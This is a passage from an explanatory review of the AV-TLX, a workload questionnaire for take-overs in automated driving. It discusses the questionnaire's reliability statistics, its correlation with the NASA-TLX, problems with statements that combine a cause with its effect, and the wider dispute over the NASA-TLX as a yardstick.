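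The team don't report an average for the automated-driving statements, but their other figures imply that it was between about 3.0 and 3.5. The take-over average of 3.2 falls within that range, so the questionnaire registered little difference between riding and taking over, even though workload should rise sharply when a driver has to take control. This may be because the two sets of statements ask about different things, in which case comparing the scores can't show which stage was harder.

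### Consistency between the answers

Mosaferchi and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which they call excellent reliability. Alpha rises when people who score high on one question also tend to score high on the others. Many researchers regard 0.7 as adequate.

Alpha also rises with the number of questions. If k questions have an average correlation of r with one another, alpha is roughly kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). An average correlation of only 0.24 gives an alpha of 0.86 with 19 questions, but about 0.65 with six.

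The AV-TLX's alpha may be higher than the NASA-TLX's simply because the AV-TLX is longer. Babaei and colleagues found an alpha of 0.74 for the NASA-TLX in a typing experiment, and *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a study of people using a computer mouse, reports 0.69. By the same formula, the average correlations among the NASA-TLX's six scales were about 0.32 and 0.27, slightly higher than among the AV-TLX's statements. The participants and tasks were different, so this doesn't establish that the NASA-TLX is more consistent.

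Alpha also doesn't show whether the eight categories are distinct or whether a driver would give similar answers after a second identical trip, and the team did not test either.

### Agreement with the NASA-TLX

The correlation between students' overall scores on the two questionnaires was 0.6, so the scores shared about 36% of their variation. With 25 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.80, so the true relationship could be anywhere from weak to strong. A study would need around 160 people to narrow the interval to about 0.5 to 0.7.

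Mosaferchi and colleagues consider a correlation of about 0.5 or more acceptable, and much of the interval lies above that. They cite one comparison of workload questionnaires that described 0.49 as good and another that found correlations of 0.95 or more. These figures are so far apart that it is hard to say what correlation counts as success.

The test's design could have raised or lowered the correlation. The students filled in both questionnaires within minutes of each other, so anyone who tends to give high ratings would have done so on both. But they also drove manually for a third of the session, which the NASA-TLX covered, while the AV-TLX has no statements about ordinary manual driving.

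The team also compared individual categories with the NASA-TLX scales they considered related:

| AV-TLX category | NASA-TLX scale | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | Physical demand | 0.58 |
| Frustration | Frustration | 0.59 |
| Contextual stress | Frustration | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Temporal demand | Temporal demand | 0.004 (not significant) |
| Personal performance | Performance | 0.001 (not significant) |

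(The team give a p-value of 0.81 for temporal demand. With 25 people, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.05, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

Mosaferchi's team argue that the correlations are missing because the questions differ. On the NASA-TLX, students rated time pressure during the whole drive, while the AV-TLX statement concerns only the time available for taking over. The NASA-TLX also covers success in the whole task, while the AV-TLX covers managing personal activities and take-overs without strain.

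This is plausible, but the physical and frustration questions also differ between the questionnaires and still correlated at almost 0.6. The AV-TLX's two frustration statements, for instance, are much narrower than the NASA-TLX's question about feeling irritated or discouraged in general. The team explain those correlations by what the questions have in common. Because this kind of explanation can account for both agreement and disagreement after the fact, it needs a new test in which researchers predict beforehand which categories will correlate.

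One of the gaps may be partly due to the NASA-TLX's performance scale, which runs in the opposite direction to the other five. In *Tipping the Scales*, a doctoral thesis on the questionnaire's design, Taylor (2026) found that this reversal contributes to confusion and wrong answers. If a few of the 25 students misread the scale, their answers could have hidden a real correlation. With a sample this small, a measured correlation of zero is also compatible with a true one of up to about 0.4 in either direction.

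The team also find it encouraging that their average NASA-TLX score, 41.8, is close to scores from earlier studies of automated driving. The inexperienced drivers tested by Stapel and colleagues averaged about 43 on a busy road. But Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers on all sorts of tasks in which the average NASA-TLX score was also 42, so a score near 42 is unremarkable. The match also involves only the NASA-TLX scores in this test, so it isn't evidence about the AV-TLX.

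### Statements that combine a cause with its effect

Most AV-TLX statements are claims that a possible cause of workload raised or lowered the driver's load. To respond to the statement about trust, for example, drivers have to judge how demanding the trip was and how demanding it would have been if they had trusted the sensors less. The second judgement is hard to make after one trip.

Disagreement is also ambiguous. A driver might disagree with the statement that trusting the sensors reduced her load either because she didn't trust them or because she trusted them but the trip was easy anyway. If a high score means high workload, disagreeing raises her score in both cases.

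A driver who finds the whole trip effortless could score 42 out of 100, above the average for the students in the test. She would strongly agree that she managed her own activities and the take-overs without strain, and strongly disagree with all nine complaints. But she would also strongly disagree with the other eight favourable statements, because she had no load for the car to reduce.

This format is useful because a designer knows where to start if many drivers agree that the displays added to their load. But a list of causes does not measure how much workload they produced. A driver may have fog or a badly placed display without the other, so there is no obvious reason why answers about them should correlate. A questionnaire could separate workload from its causes, with questions first about how demanding the take-over was and then about which features made it harder or easier.

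Drivers may also be unable to tell what caused their workload. Babaei and colleagues warn that workload questionnaires can then miss real changes in workload during complex tasks. For example, a driver who takes over in fog after doing a puzzle may know that the takeover was hard but not whether the fog or the puzzle made it hard.

### The dispute over the NASA-TLX as a yardstick

The comparison with the NASA-TLX is useful only if the NASA-TLX measures workload well, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Its defenders point to four decades of use. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could forecast people's NASA-TLX scores. They chose the questionnaire partly because it is widely used, and cite independent evaluations of its reliability and sensitivity. They also cite an August 2026 review by Juyoung Lee and others, which counted 522 papers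 using it between 2006 and 2024 at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference. In 2024, the NASA-TLX appeared in nearly 10% of CHI papers.

Although the questionnaire is widely used, its scores are hard to compare because researchers use it in different ways. Babaei and colleagues examined a random sample of 75 CHI papers and found 22 different terms for what it was supposed to measure, including "difficulty" and "effort". Only 14 papers explicitly reported using the unweighted version and two the weighted version, and 14 described changes to the scales. Taylor found that the format of the scales and the rounding of answers also affect the ratings.

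Weighting can change scores substantially. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) reports that seven people who completed the full procedure averaged 65 with weights and 52 without them. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo recommend the full version because it shows what each person considers the main source of workload. They also warn that researchers who modify an established questionnaire can no longer compare their results with earlier ones. Their study had only 20 participants, but the warning applies to the AV-TLX, whose scores can't be compared directly with decades of NASA-TLX results.

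More seriously, the NASA-TLX may not detect changes in workload. Babaei's team had 98 people type with a single key by selecting groups of letters as they lit up. In the hard version, the letters changed twice as fast and people needed about twice as many steps per character. Yet they rated the hard version at 48 and the easy version at 52, and the difference was not significant. The ratings correlated only weakly with typing performance (−0.23) and with another workload questionnaire based on multiple resource theory (0.23).

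Babaei and colleagues stress that one experiment can't invalidate a questionnaire. Each person tried only one version of the typing task, so nobody could compare it with an easier or harder one. The NASA-TLX has done better in some driving research. On the test track near Stuttgart, for example, the same drivers rated all three modes and reported clearly lower workload in Level 3. The NASA-TLX therefore seems more useful for comparing conditions that each driver has experienced than for judging a single drive. In the AV-TLX's first test, each student made only one drive and rated it once.

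The NASA-TLX's six scales tend to correlate with one another, and the two sides also interpret this differently. Kuo and colleagues quote Sandra Hart, one of its developers, who saw the correlation as a sign that the scales all measure aspects of the same thing. Babaei's team consider much of the overlap redundant and think fewer scales could give the same results. Overlap does little harm if a researcher wants one overall score, but it makes the causes of workload harder to identify, and identifying them is the main reason for dividing the AV-TLX into eight categories.

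Testing whether those categories are distinct would require many more people. A scale database at George Mason University uses a guideline of ten people for every question in the first draft, which would mean 230 people for the AV-TLX. The database gives NASA's questionnaire a rating of only 38% against its guidelines, and the sample-size guideline is one of those the questionnaire fails. Mosaferchi and colleagues call their small sample the test's most important limitation and recommend larger studies with more varied drives, including some on real roads.

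Settling the dispute would not establish the value of the AV-TLX. A correlation of 0.6 with the NASA-TLX is little support if the NASA-TLX is a poor measure, and if it is a good one, researchers need a reason to replace it with a questionnaire three times as long. The best reason would be evidence that the AV-TLX detects something the NASA-TLX misses. Researchers could give the same drivers five-second and 60-second warnings on the same road, in varied order, and check which questionnaire better distinguishes the two. They could also add a detection response task during the automated ride, so that the comparison doesn't depend entirely on drivers' ratings.

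### Use since publication

No study using or revising the AV-TLX seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The University of Salerno's record of the published version by Mosaferchi and colleagues lists one citation in Scopus and one in Web of Science. The published abstract describes the simulator as "medium fidelity", while the preprint's abstract describes it as "high fidelity", but both report the same reliability and correlation with the NASA-TLX. Researchers studying Level 3 take-overs have continued to use the older NASA-TLX, as Azimi's team did in 2026.
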